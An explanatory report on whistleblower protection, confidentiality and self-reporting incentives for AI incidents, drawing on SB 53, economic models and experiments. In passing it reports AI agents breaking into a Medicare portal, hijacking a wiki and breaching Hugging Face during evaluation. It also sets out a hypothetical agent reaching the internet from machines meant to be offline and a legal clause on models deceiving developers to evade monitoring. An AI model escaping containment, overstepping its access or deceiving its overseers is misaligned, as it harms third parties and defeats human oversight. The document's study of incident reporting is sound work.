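# Protecting people and companies that report AI incidents from retaliation and reputational harm

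## Who reports AI incidents and what reporting can cost them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaches its safety limits. For example, a chatbot may give a patient dangerous advice, or an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) may escape the closed environment where its developer is testing it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Engineers and regulators can learn from both if somebody reports them, but the people best placed to do so often risk losing their jobs and a large holding of shares. A company that reports its own failure risks its reputation. Lawmakers and safety agencies have spent decades trying to reduce these risks in fields such as aviation and medicine, and have only recently begun to do so for AI.

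Definitions differ on whether an event must cause harm to count as an incident. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses "AI incident" only for actual harm to people, rights, property, infrastructure or the environment, and "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also count near misses as incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a law on developers of the most powerful models, uses a much narrower term, "critical safety incident". The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single event of certain kinds. It also covers loss of control over a model, and tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model),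 if these kill or injure someone. An event that causes no harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

If an AI agent accesses the internet when it wasn't supposed to and harms no one, the OECD would classify the event as a hazard at most. Wei and Heim would call it an incident if it could have caused harm. In California, the company may well not have to report it.

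### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone can spot a bad answer from a public chatbot, but many other incidents happen where only the developer can see them: in tests of unreleased models, in the logs of agents at work, or in a company's own use of a system before it goes on sale. Victims sometimes notice an incident themselves. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, noticed a July 2026 breach that *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (PYMNTS, 2026) attributes to pre-release models under evaluation. In other cases, the victim doesn't notice. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, took months to disclose that its agents had broken into an Australian Medicare data portal, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026).

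Independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, writes that the company had reportedly known for months. Gizmodo gives a shorter period, citing two anonymous people who told Reuters that OpenAI had learned of the event weeks earlier. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged an investigation. Nolan concludes that companies still control which of their safety failures become public. The wiki case is a partial exception because the agents left traces on somebody else's website, which an event confined to a company's own machines would not do.

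Public databases do not fill the gap. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found only two that tried to capture AI harms of every kind, and both relied on the public to submit media reports. The AI Incident Database held 547 distinct incidents in September 2023. The AIAAIC Repository had more than 1,100 entries that July, though it counts controversies as well as incidents. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, think that such databases hold a small fraction of all incidents. Nobody has counted the rest, but hospital data make this a reasonable guess. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Events that harm no one rarely make the news, so databases built from media reports are most likely to omit near misses.

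Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that employees can detect AI risks far better than any regulator, because the technology moves fast and few people outside the companies understand it. Their guide, *AI Whistleblowing Law*, comes from two groups that campaign for stronger whistleblower protection. It reports that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, while internal audits uncover 16.5%. The comparison applies only loosely to AI, because fraud is illegal everywhere and has familiar signs, while a worker who sees an AI system misbehave may not know whether it matters or whether any law forbids it.

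In an invented case, a test engineer at a large AI developer in California is reading the logs of an evaluation. She finds that an unreleased model, working as an agent on machines that should have been offline, found an internet connection and used it, but she sees no sign of damage. She asks a colleague which authority the company told and learns that it filed no report. Perhaps a dozen people can open those logs, and if they all keep quiet, nobody outside the company will find out.

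The company may have broken no law. When no one is hurt, SB 53 requires a report only if the model used deception to get past its developer's controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That is hard to determine from a log.

### Who can report, and to whom

Employees like the engineer have the widest choice of recipients. Inside the company, she can tell her manager. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and to share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Outside the company, she can go to California's Attorney General or a federal authority. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal research institute, explains that California protects any employee who tells a government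 agency that a developer failed to file a required incident report, if she has reasonable cause to believe it. She is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, which matters because the definition of an incident is so hard to apply.

She can go to the press or the shared databases, but California's law does not protect her if she does. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Nolan, says the law protects disclosures to government, to law enforcement or inside the company, but not to private third parties or journalists. Bullock doubts that it should protect disclosures to outside AI safety organisations. Even Ganz and Koch do not recommend protecting public disclosure in the United States. They call such protection unprecedented there, but note that international best practice allows it in cases of grave or urgent danger.

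A contractor may read the same logs as an employee but have much less legal protection. AI companies often hire contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. California's whistleblower law covers only employees. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time and long-term for one company might persuade a court to count them as an employee, but it finds no protection for firms that provide evaluations. These firms also depend on the developer for access. OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the research group Redwood Research six days to examine one of its 2026 incidents on site, and critics thought METR got too little time and access. Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be tactful, though this does not prove that any of them has withheld information.

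Outside researchers work at universities, at non-profits or alone. They test public products or follow the traces AI agents leave on other people's websites, and they can report what they find to the company, an incident database, the press or the state. Under California's SB 53, any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public.

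The fourth kind of reporter is the company itself. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the same Office, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to a million dollars per violation. A developer may report incidents below the critical threshold voluntarily, publish them on its blog or keep them internal. Dixon and Frase argue for combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public, because each leaves gaps when used alone.

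### What a report can cost

Retaliation is any harmful act against a reporter because of the report. Dismissal is the most obvious form. Other forms are easier to deny, such as a punitive transfer, a withheld promotion or a quiet loss of duties. Workers at AI companies can also have unusually large sums at stake. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with 44 to 57% in equity. That comes to roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year in shares or similar instruments. Existing whistleblower statutes do not explicitly mention such pay, though Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let a wronged worker recover it. A worker whose visa depends on the employer can lose the right to stay in the country, which also makes it hard to fight the case. The company may also sue a reporter who signed a secrecy agreement.

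Reporting an incident can also make it harder to find another job. A former employer can privately call someone a troublemaker, and a company does not have to explain why it did not call an applicant back, so blacklisting is hard to prove. The person's family can be harmed too. LawAI points out that in the San Francisco Bay Area both spouses often work in AI, and that SB 53 does not protect family members.

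Contractors and evaluators who report an incident can lose their contract with the company or their access to its systems. Outside researchers have no job at the company to lose, but they usually test its systems through accounts that the company can close.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a dismissal was retaliation. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), say the company used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. The real reason for a dismissal may matter less to colleagues deciding whether to speak up than what they believe the reason was. A chilling effect occurs when people who have not been punished stay silent because they have seen punishment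 or expect it. Even a justified dismissal can have this effect if the reasons stay secret. SB 53 requires courts to consider the chilling effect when they decide whether to grant a worker temporary relief.

A company that reports an incident risks bad press, lawsuits and enforcement. Nolan reports that around the time OpenAI announced it had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents, California's Attorney General issued an investigative subpoena to the company and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Disclosure alone may not explain the reaction. Much of the anger was about delay, and Australia's prime minister complained about how long OpenAI took to speak up, so staying silent also hurt the company. A rival could reasonably conclude that it should report early, or that it should keep fewer records that others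 could find. Wei and Heim cite research showing that firms which expect their incident documents to turn up in litigation may deliberately keep fewer of them, which would leave the test engineer with no log to read.

### Five safeguards

Five kinds of protection go by similar names and do different work.

- Anti-retaliation law makes it unlawful to punish a worker for a protected disclosure, which is a report that meets the law's conditions on speaker, subject, belief and recipient, but the worker usually suffers the punishment first and sues afterwards.
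- Limited immunity spares a person or company that breached a rule inadvertently, and reports it in time, the penalty for that breach; it does not restrain an angry employer or an injured customer with a lawyer.
- Confidentiality keeps the reporter's name from the employer and the public while the recipient knows it, so a leak, a court order or a telling detail in the text can still expose the reporter.
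- With anonymity not even the recipient learns the name, though investigators then struggle to ask follow-up questions and a small circle of possible authors may give the reporter away.
- Legal privilege for the report stops opponents from using the document itself as evidence in court, and leaves them free to prove the same facts by other means.

Designers can combine these protections, as NASA does in its confidential reporting system for American aviation. SB 53 includes only some of them. It forbids retaliation and requires the anonymous internal channel, but LawAI expects that companies could often work out who wrote a report, and finds nothing in the act that explicitly bars them from trying. The test engineer, one of a dozen people with access to the logs, would be fairly easy to identify. If she went to the Attorney General instead, the law would protect her from retaliation but would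 not require that office to keep her name secret. The act gives her company some protection by exempting incident reports from California's public records law, so a newspaper cannot obtain them by request. But it does not bar their use in lawsuits or offer leniency to a developer that comes forward promptly.

In 2024, Croxton and colleagues proposed a national reporting hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards and does not punish. Reporters could reveal their names to its staff alone. The proposal also called for anti-retaliation law as a separate safeguard. This makes sense because confidentiality at the hub doesn't protect a worker whose employer finds out some other way.

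It is harder to establish how much any of this changes behaviour. Wei and Heim conclude from research in other industries that fear of identification and reprisal is a primary reason individuals do not report, and that the fear persists even in anonymous systems. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded the reports from discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over documents. But the physicians might not report more in practice.

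Two questions therefore apply to every kind of evidence: does fear suppress reports, and does the safeguard increase them? Economists have modelled when a witness is better off staying silent. Experiments and changes in law let researchers compare people with and without a safeguard, while surveys record what workers say they would do and what later happened to those who spoke up. Aviation, rail and hospitals have decades of reports to count, and courts and agencies have records of who won their cases. There is less evidence on AI itself. It consists of disputed cases since 2020, company contracts and policies, and laws that are mostly too new to have much of a track record.

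## Models of when a witness speaks or stays silent

Economists usually treat the decision to report as a comparison between what a witness expects to gain and what she expects to lose. In the simplest version, she reports if:

(chance the report leads to a fix × value she places on the fix) + sense of duty > chance of retaliation × loss from retaliation

The value of the fix is its value to the witness, which may be far smaller than its value to the public. Her sense of duty is measured by what she would give up to have done the right thing, even if speaking up changed nothing. Putting dollar figures on either is artificial, but it lets us compare them with a lost salary.

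### The engineer's numbers

Suppose the test engineer who found the unauthorised internet connection has $1.5 million in unvested shares, which she forfeits if she leaves before a set date. If she were fired, she would lose the shares and $500,000 in pay while she looked for work, a total of $2 million. She would pay $400,000 to see the problem fixed and $100,000 for a clear conscience. She thinks a report has a 30% chance of leading to a fix and a 20% chance of getting her fired.

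The equity figure is not excessive, since OpenAI's British subsidiary recorded about £168 million in share awards for an average of 110 employees in 2025, or roughly £1.5 million each (Eastmoney, *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励*, 2026). The 20% risk of retaliation is a guess. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found retaliation in 57 to 67% of its cases, but the cases came from lists of famous whistleblowers, and raising a concern privately with a manager is probably safer.

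| Situation | Expected gain, including duty | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 30% chance of a fix, 20% chance of retaliation | $220,000 | $400,000 | Silent |
| Chance of a fix doubles to 60% | $340,000 | $400,000 | Silent |
| Chance of retaliation halves to 10% | $220,000 | $200,000 | Reports |
| Fix certain, but chance of retaliation 30% | $500,000 | $600,000 | Silent |

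Cutting the retaliation risk by ten percentage points is worth $200,000 to the witness, while raising the chance of a fix by ten points is worth only $40,000. A one-point change in the retaliation risk matters more to her than a one-point change in the chance of a fix whenever she would lose more from retaliation than the fix is worth to her. Many AI employees are in that position because they have large equity grants.

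A contractor without equity may be in the opposite position. Suppose he also values the fix at $400,000 but would lose only $150,000 to retaliation, and acting on his sense of duty is worth $20,000 to him. He thinks retaliation is 60% likely and a fix only 10% likely, so he compares an expected gain of $60,000 with an expected loss of $90,000 and stays silent. If the risk of retaliation fell by ten percentage points, his expected loss would still be $75,000 and he would stay silent, but if the chance of a fix rose by ten points instead, his expected gain would be $100,000 and he would report.

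This arithmetic treats the chance of a fix and the chance of retaliation as independent, which they may not be. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models reporting in Britain's National Health Service and assumes that managers punish a reporter only when they reject the report. Under that assumption, a higher chance of a fix also lowers the risk of retaliation. If the engineer's 20% risk comes entirely from the 70% of cases in which the company does nothing, doubling the chance of a fix cuts the risk to about 11%. Her expected loss falls to about $229,000, below her gain of $340,000, so she reports after all. Which assumption fits depends on the employer, because some companies would thank an engineer who turned out to be right, while others would resent her more once a regulator had agreed with her.

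The sense of duty is the hardest term to measure. Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 87% of their cases, but this doesn't show that most workers have a strong sense of duty, because the sample excludes workers whose sense of duty was too weak to outweigh the risk of reporting. Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, show that the best response to tip-offs, and the best penalty for the wrongdoer, depend on why people report. For example, people who mainly want the problem fixed will stop reporting to a regulator that ignores tips, while those who mainly want a clear conscience may continue.

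### How one dismissal silences colleagues

The engineer doesn't know the true chance of retaliation, so she has to estimate it from what she sees happen to other people, which is how the chilling effect works.

Suppose a colleague with the same stakes thinks there is a 20% chance that their employer punishes people who report. A punishing company dismisses half of the people who report, in retaliation. A tolerant company dismisses 5% of them, for unrelated reasons. The colleague therefore estimates the risk of retaliation at 20% of 50%, or 10%. She would report at any risk below 11%, so for now she is willing to speak.

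Then someone who reported an incident loses his job. Imagine 100 companies, 20 of them punishing and 80 tolerant, with one reporter in each. The punishing companies would dismiss ten reporters and the tolerant ones four. Ten of the 14 dismissals would be at punishing companies, so after seeing one, the colleague should think there is a 71% chance that she works for a punishing company. Her estimate of the retaliation risk rises from 10% to 36%, and her expected loss from $200,000 to about $714,000. Everyone else who started with her beliefs and heard the same news makes the same adjustment.

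This calculation does not include the true reason for the dismissal, so disputed dismissals like OpenAI's can deter reports whichever side is right. A statement from the company does little to reassure colleagues, because a company that punishes reporting would issue the same one. Evidence that such a company could not easily produce, such as an independent finding of misconduct by the dismissed employee, would reassure them more.

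Colleagues' estimate comes back down slowly. On these numbers, they would have to see four people report and keep their jobs before it fell below 11% again. Confidential reporting makes that harder, because colleagues don't hear about the reporters it protected.

### When several people saw the same thing

A dozen people can open the engineer's logs. Free riding can make a report less likely with twelve witnesses than with one.

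At a 10% risk of retaliation, the engineer would report if she were the only witness. If there is a second witness with identical stakes, each would rather the other reported, because both benefit from the fix but only the reporter risks her job. Reporting costs the engineer a net $100,000: her $200,000 expected loss minus the $100,000 she places on a clear conscience. Her report brings her an expected $120,000 from the fix, but only if nobody else comes forward. Reporting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else stays silent is at least 100/120, or about 83%.

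If all the witnesses reason alike, they reach an equilibrium in which each finds reporting and silence equally attractive. Each witness stays silent 83% of the time when there are two, and more than 98% of the time when there are twelve. The chance that nobody reports rises from zero with one witness to 69% with two and 82% with twelve. A strong enough sense of duty prevents this, because a witness who cares mainly about her own conduct isn't satisfied by a colleague's report.

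Other witnesses can also make a person more willing to report, because a second report makes the first more believable and a company finds it harder to punish five people than one. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) analyses several potential victims of one abuser and finds that, when conviction carries a heavy punishment, each is more willing to report if she expects others to. In this model, the need to coordinate can leave the reports almost uninformative, and one proposed remedy is to punish the convicted abuser less. The result may not carry over to the engineer's team, because the victims in the model have separate experiences, while the twelve engineers can all read the same log.

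Colleagues may also have their own reasons to keep quiet. Corroborating a report means giving evidence, Ercole argues, and giving evidence invites questions about the witness's own conduct. The engineer who set up the supposedly offline machines would have to explain why one of them was online. In Ercole's model, colleagues support a report only if the problem is more severe than:

[k + φH + (s / (1 − s)) × Δ] / B

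Here k is the trouble of getting involved, φH is the harm a witness risks by exposing her own conduct, and B is the credit, per unit of severity, for having backed a report that proves right. Δ is how much better off a colleague is if she stayed out of a report that managers reject, and s is the share of colleagues whose support managers require before they accept a report. Δ is multiplied by one if managers require support from half the team and by four if they require 80%, so at 80% only a much more serious problem will bring colleagues forward.

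Nothing in that formula depends on how well the law protects the original reporter. Ercole concludes that employment protection can produce more reports without making managers accept any more of them. In the model, managers' trust in reports also declines slowly, because new managers inherit files that record a rejected report as "unsubstantiated" without recording why. Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who corroborate a report, modelled on the leniency that competition authorities offer to cartel members. The argument is theoretical, but it draws attention to these colleagues, whom most whistleblower laws leave out.

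### Why few reports need not mean few incidents

Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel's *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019) explains how intimidation can keep reports rare even when incidents are common. A regulator that receives two reports a year may not know whether there were ten incidents or hundreds. In the paper's model, an agent may misbehave, a monitor sees the misbehaviour, and a principal can intervene but cannot verify what the monitor tells it. For AI, these three could be the developer, the engineer and a regulator.

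The developer threatens to punish the engineer if the regulator intervenes. If the regulator inspects whenever she reports and never otherwise, the developer can tell from an inspection that she reported. The developer also gives up almost nothing by making the threat, because when it works, she stays silent, no inspection follows, and the developer never has to punish anyone. A regulator that acts on every report can therefore end up receiving none, and its records will look the same as if the industry were very safe.

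Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the principal must sometimes intervene when nobody has reported, and must not always intervene when somebody has. The developer then cannot be sure from an inspection that the engineer reported. If it punishes her after every inspection, it will sometimes punish her when she has kept quiet, which gives her less reason to stay silent.

Suppose the developer always dismisses the engineer after an inspection, and an inspection always fixes the problem. If her report raises the chance of an inspection by x, she expects to gain x × $400,000, plus the $100,000 that doing her duty is worth to her, and to lose an extra x × $2 million. She reports only if x is below about 6%, so the regulator has to promise that her report will barely change the chance of an inspection. If a law guaranteed her enough compensation to cut her loss from dismissal to $600,000,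 x could be as high as 50%. Blurring therefore works much better with anti-retaliation law than alone.

*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) formalizes the same trade-off for audits, with AI developers as a leading example. Even if a report is completely confidential, the employer can guess who made it when an auditor arrives the following week and only three people knew about the problem. The paper therefore requires that adding or removing one report change the probability of any pattern of audits by at most δ. Seeing the audits then improves an employer's chance of correctly guessing whether a particular report exists by at most δ/2, even if the employer knows everything else.

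Richter and Kusner prove that an auditor can meet this standard by following the reports some of the time and picking a target at random the rest of the time, but that this works badly. With 20 possible targets and δ set at 10%, the auditor would have to ignore the reports at least 89% of the time. It would miss the most-reported target at least 85% of the time, compared with 95% if it always picked at random. They propose a better method, in which the auditor keeps a running count of reports about each target, adds random noise to the counts and uses the noisy totals to choose a target. Its errors shrink as the most-reported target's lead over the others grows.

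This approach helps when many people complain about one company, but it does little for a lone engineer because its guarantee limits the effect of any single report. If that limit, δ, is 10%, her report raises the chance of an audit by at most ten percentage points.

### Garbled reporting

In a survey that uses garbled reporting, software leaves every "yes" unchanged and changes a random share of the "no" answers to "yes" before anyone sees them. An employer who obtains the data cannot prove that a worker whose answer is recorded as "yes" actually gave that answer.

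Let p be the share of workers who truly answer "yes" and g the share of "no" answers that the software flips. The recorded share y consists of the true reports plus the flipped answers:

y = p + (1 − p)g

Subtracting g from both sides gives y − g = p(1 − g), and so:

p = (y − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose 10% of 1,000 workers answer "yes" and the software flips 20% of "no" answers to "yes". It then records the 100 real reports plus 180 of the 900 "no" answers, for a total of 280, or 28%. A regulator who knows the flip rate can recover the true share: (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.10. But each recorded report has only a 36% chance (100 in 280) of being real.

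A suspicious employer might still find 36% interesting, since it is more than three times the 10% it would assume about a random worker. Flipping half of the "no" answers would lower the figure to 18% but make the estimate noisier. p counts only people willing to answer "yes", so it leaves out anyone still too frightened to do so.

With garbling, the software flips answers, so a frightened worker can't prevent it. In the older method of randomised response, she privately follows a chance device that sometimes tells her to say "yes" regardless of the truth, and she can ignore it and say "no". *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) shows that in theory this makes randomised response no better than asking directly, and its laboratory experiments favour garbling. A field test at a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer, reported in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*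 (González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues), also favours garbling.

The method is much less useful for investigating one particular incident. Of every 100 workers in the example, investigators would have 28 to follow up, 18 of whom would have nothing to tell them. The protection also ends once an investigator asks a real reporter what she saw, because she must either describe it, which gives her away, or deny having reported. A recorded "yes" contains no log, date or model name, so a regulator could learn from garbled reports that agents at a company often reach the internet when they shouldn't, but not which agent did so on a particular day.

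### When the company is the witness

A company deciding whether to report itself faces a similar calculation. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, gave the standard account. A violator who comes forward pays a known sanction. One who stays quiet faces some chance of detection and a heavier sanction if caught. The violator reports if:

sanction for reporting ≤ chance of detection × sanction if caught

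If the authority sets the two sides equal, breaking the rule is no more attractive than before, and the authority saves the cost of finding violators who come forward. Kaplow and Shavell therefore recommend such schemes over enforcement without self-reporting.

The violator in their model pays only a sanction, but an AI developer can also lose its reputation. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a developer $50 million in bad press and lost business, and another $20 million in customers who switch to rivals that have reported nothing. If the developer hides the incident and it comes out anyway, the concealment raises the damage to $100 million, and the developer also pays a $1 million penalty, the maximum for a violation of California's SB 53. Reporting costs $70 million for certain and silence costs $101 million if discovered, so the developer reports only if it thinks the chance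 of discovery is above 69%.

The penalty has little effect here, since doubling it to $2 million moves the threshold by less than one percentage point. If the chance of discovery were 20%, the penalty would have to be $250 million to make reporting worthwhile. Limited immunity would not help either, because none of the $70 million is a fine. De-identification, which means removing anything that could show who made a report or which organisation it concerns, could help a great deal if it kept the developer's name out of the news.

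The developer's decision also depends on what its rivals do. If they reported their own incidents, the $20 million disadvantage would disappear and the threshold would fall to about 50%. When the chance of discovery is between 50 and 69%, the developer therefore reports only if it expects its rivals to, so an industry could settle into either reporting or silence. A mandatory duty to report might lead companies to report, provided that they believe their rivals will comply.

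The effect of a duty to report depends on whether anyone would find out about those who don't. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a formal model of AI vendors, a reporting duty makes vendors do more to prevent harm only in proportion to the chance that an incident reaches the regulator in a form it can act on, so a duty with a narrow scope or weak follow-up achieves little. Ercole reaches a similar conclusion about hospital managers, for whom heavier legal liability makes little difference if a rejected report is unlikely to come to light.

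Employees are one of the main ways incidents come to light, so protecting them also puts pressure on the company to report. If each of twelve witnesses has an independent 10% chance of going to the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 72%, just enough to make this developer report first. In the free-riding example, where each witness spoke less than 2% of the time, the chance that at least one would speak was 18%, and the developer would have kept quiet.

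But a company can also reduce the chance of discovery by keeping fewer records or burying what its own investigators find, which violators in Kaplow and Shavell's model cannot do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, points to evidence of this in cyber insurance. A larger penalty gives a company more reason to report and more reason not to investigate. The proposal favours clearer liability and an easy, anonymised channel for voluntary reports.

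### Where AI laboratories differ

Several of these models work best with large numbers of interchangeable witnesses, which AI laboratories often don't have. In a garbled survey of 1,000 workers with a true rate of 10%, randomly changing one "no" in five to "yes" raises the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) from about 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points, which is tolerable. In a team of twelve, the standard error with garbling would be about 16 points, larger than the rate itself.

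In a small team, the details that make a report easier to act on also tend to identify the person who made it. If the engineer leaves out the command the agent used to get online, she lowers her risk of retaliation but also the chance of a fix. Moving the decision to an outside auditor doesn't solve this if the auditor has to ask for a particular log, because the request could identify her too.

A small industry is an advantage for random audits. A regulator that supervised five developers and audited one at random each month would visit each about every five months even without any reports, so a visit shortly after a report would not look especially strange.

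The $2 million estimate of the engineer's loss assumed that she would find another job on similar terms. Few companies train the most advanced models, and if their managers talk to each other, one dismissal could make it hard for her to find work in much of the field. Her losses could also last for years. VoxDev, a site that summarises economic research, describes a 2023 study by Adams-Prassl and colleagues in which people who reported violence by a co-worker suffered large losses of employment and earnings for at least five years. Reporting violence at work is very different from reporting a runaway agent, so the study is only a reason not to count just a single year's pay. Workers at other AI companies who hear about a dismissal may also come to see reporting as riskier, particularly if they expect their employers to behave alike.

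Finally, the inequality treats every dollar as equally valuable to the witness, which is doubtful now that some AI employees are so rich. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, puts average staff holdings at about $44 million per employee when Anthropic goes public, though early hires pull that average up. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings. An engineer with several million dollars in the bank may find it easier to risk another million than someone with a mortgage and no savings.

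But she still owns shares in the company she would be reporting. If she holds the average amount, a 1% fall in the share price would cost her $440,000, more than the $400,000 the engineer in the example would pay for the fix. One near miss might not move the price, but a serious incident could. Anti-retaliation law would not cover that loss, because she would suffer it even if her employer did not retaliate.

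## Experiments and changes in law

The models predict that people will report more when they have less to fear. Counts of reports are a poor test of this, because they also rise when there are more incidents. A randomised experiment avoids this problem because the two groups of workers should have seen about the same amount of wrongdoing. If the group with a safeguard reports more, the safeguard is probably the reason.

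### Garment workers in Bangladesh

The field test of garbled reporting took place at two factories of a large clothing manufacturer, whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers. González Torres and colleagues had interviewers phone 2,245 workers outside working hours and ask whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. Interviewers asked about half of the workers directly. For the others, software recorded two in every ten answers as "yes" whatever the worker said, and the interviewer explained this beforehand. The researchers excluded 101 interviews by an interviewer who had not followed the procedure.

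| Supervisor's conduct | "Yes" when asked directly | Increase with garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points (45%) |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points (290%) |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points (271%) |

The two largest percentage increases start from a very small base. Of about 400 workers in the comparison group, only six or seven reported physical harassment, and about as many reported sexual harassment. All three increases are nearly the same in percentage points, which could mean that workers who misunderstood the complicated procedure added a similar number of mistaken answers to every question. But the interviewers asked two comprehension questions, and only 8.8% of workers in the garbling group got one or both wrong. When the researchers counted all of those workers' answers as "no", the increases were still between 3.6 and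 3.8 percentage points.

They also checked whether the explanation had simply made workers trust the interviewer more. They next asked everyone directly whether the supervisor had obstructed a request for leave, and the garbling group was no more likely to say "yes". This suggests that workers understood which answers the software protected. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the garbling script also told workers that the system made it safe to report an issue. González Torres and colleagues suggest a further trial that keeps the reassuring words but guarantees only one "yes" in a hundred. If that worked equally well, the reassurance would explain the effect.

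A longer, friendlier chat before the sensitive questions had no reliable effect by itself, and neither did leaving out the worker's team and supervisor. Some evidence suggests that these safeguards helped when combined with garbling. The chat may have put men off, perhaps because all the interviewers were women.

The experiment also gives a rough measure of how much harassment the factories' own channels missed. Some workers who reported harassment when asked directly said they had already used one of these channels. Based on their answers, about 3.7% of workers had reported threats through the channels, 1.0% physical harassment and 1.9% sexual harassment. The true rates estimated from the garbled survey were at least 13.5%, 5.7% and 7.7%. If the additional workers who reported harassment under garbling had told nobody before, the company had heard from only 17 to 27% of the victims in the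 survey, depending on the type of harassment.

Victims were usually the only ones on their team. In a team where at least one surveyed worker reported sexual harassment, the chance that a second did was 8%. It was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. A company that waits for a second complaint before it investigates would miss most cases. This matters more for a contractor who sees a model misbehave in a single private session than for the test engineer, whose colleagues can open the same log.

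Nobody could check whether any particular answer was true, and the stakes were low because managers received only aggregated results. The researchers did look for signs that workers falsely accused their supervisors in the hope of being promoted. The factories informally required eight years of schooling for promotion, and garbling had no consistently larger effect on workers who met that requirement.

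### Does protection bring out false reports?

Critics of whistleblower laws worry about employees who report to save their own jobs. An engineer who expects to be dismissed for poor work might find an odd entry in a log and report it, so that the dismissal looks like retaliation. If many people did this, regulators would waste time on empty complaints and might start ignoring good ones.

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested the worry in a laboratory at the University of Hamburg. Participants, nearly all of them students, played 30 rounds in groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander. The employer could break a rule for profit, at the bystander's expense. The employee always knew whether the employer had broken the rule and could report it, truthfully or not. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report and decided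 whether to pay for an investigation, which always revealed the truth. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who then earned nothing for the round.

Half of the employees were "weak", meaning less productive than a replacement, so the employer gained by dismissing them. Employers could dismiss anyone in one version of the experiment, and anyone except an employee who had reported in the other. Each version had its own 120 participants.

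| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Weak employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| Strong employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Weak employees who reported when nothing had happened | 23% | 81% |
| Strong employees who reported when nothing had happened | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
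| Misconduct that prosecutors failed to detect | 29% | 38% |

Protection raised the share of misconduct that employees reported from 70% to about 92%, but it also led to many more false reports. Prosecutors investigated less often, which more than cancelled the gain, so they did not catch more misconduct. Employers did not misbehave significantly less. On these figures, protection would have improved detection if prosecutors had investigated at least three-quarters of the reports.

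The prosecutors had some reason to hold back. Under the game's payoffs, investigating a report was worthwhile only if the chance that it was true exceeded two-thirds. That chance was 71% without protection and 58% with it.

But false reports do not fully explain the prosecutors' reluctance. In another version of the experiment, Mechtenberg and her co-authors protected employees only if an investigation confirmed the misconduct. Compared with protecting employees after any investigation, this cut false reports by weak employees from 72% to 19% and by strong employees from 27% to 5%, while true reports hardly changed. The share of reports that were true rose from 54% to 76%. Prosecutors still investigated only 79% of reports, the same share as when any investigation brought protection and a smaller share than when employees had no protection. They may have assumed that protected employees had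 a selfish motive even after the rules had removed it.

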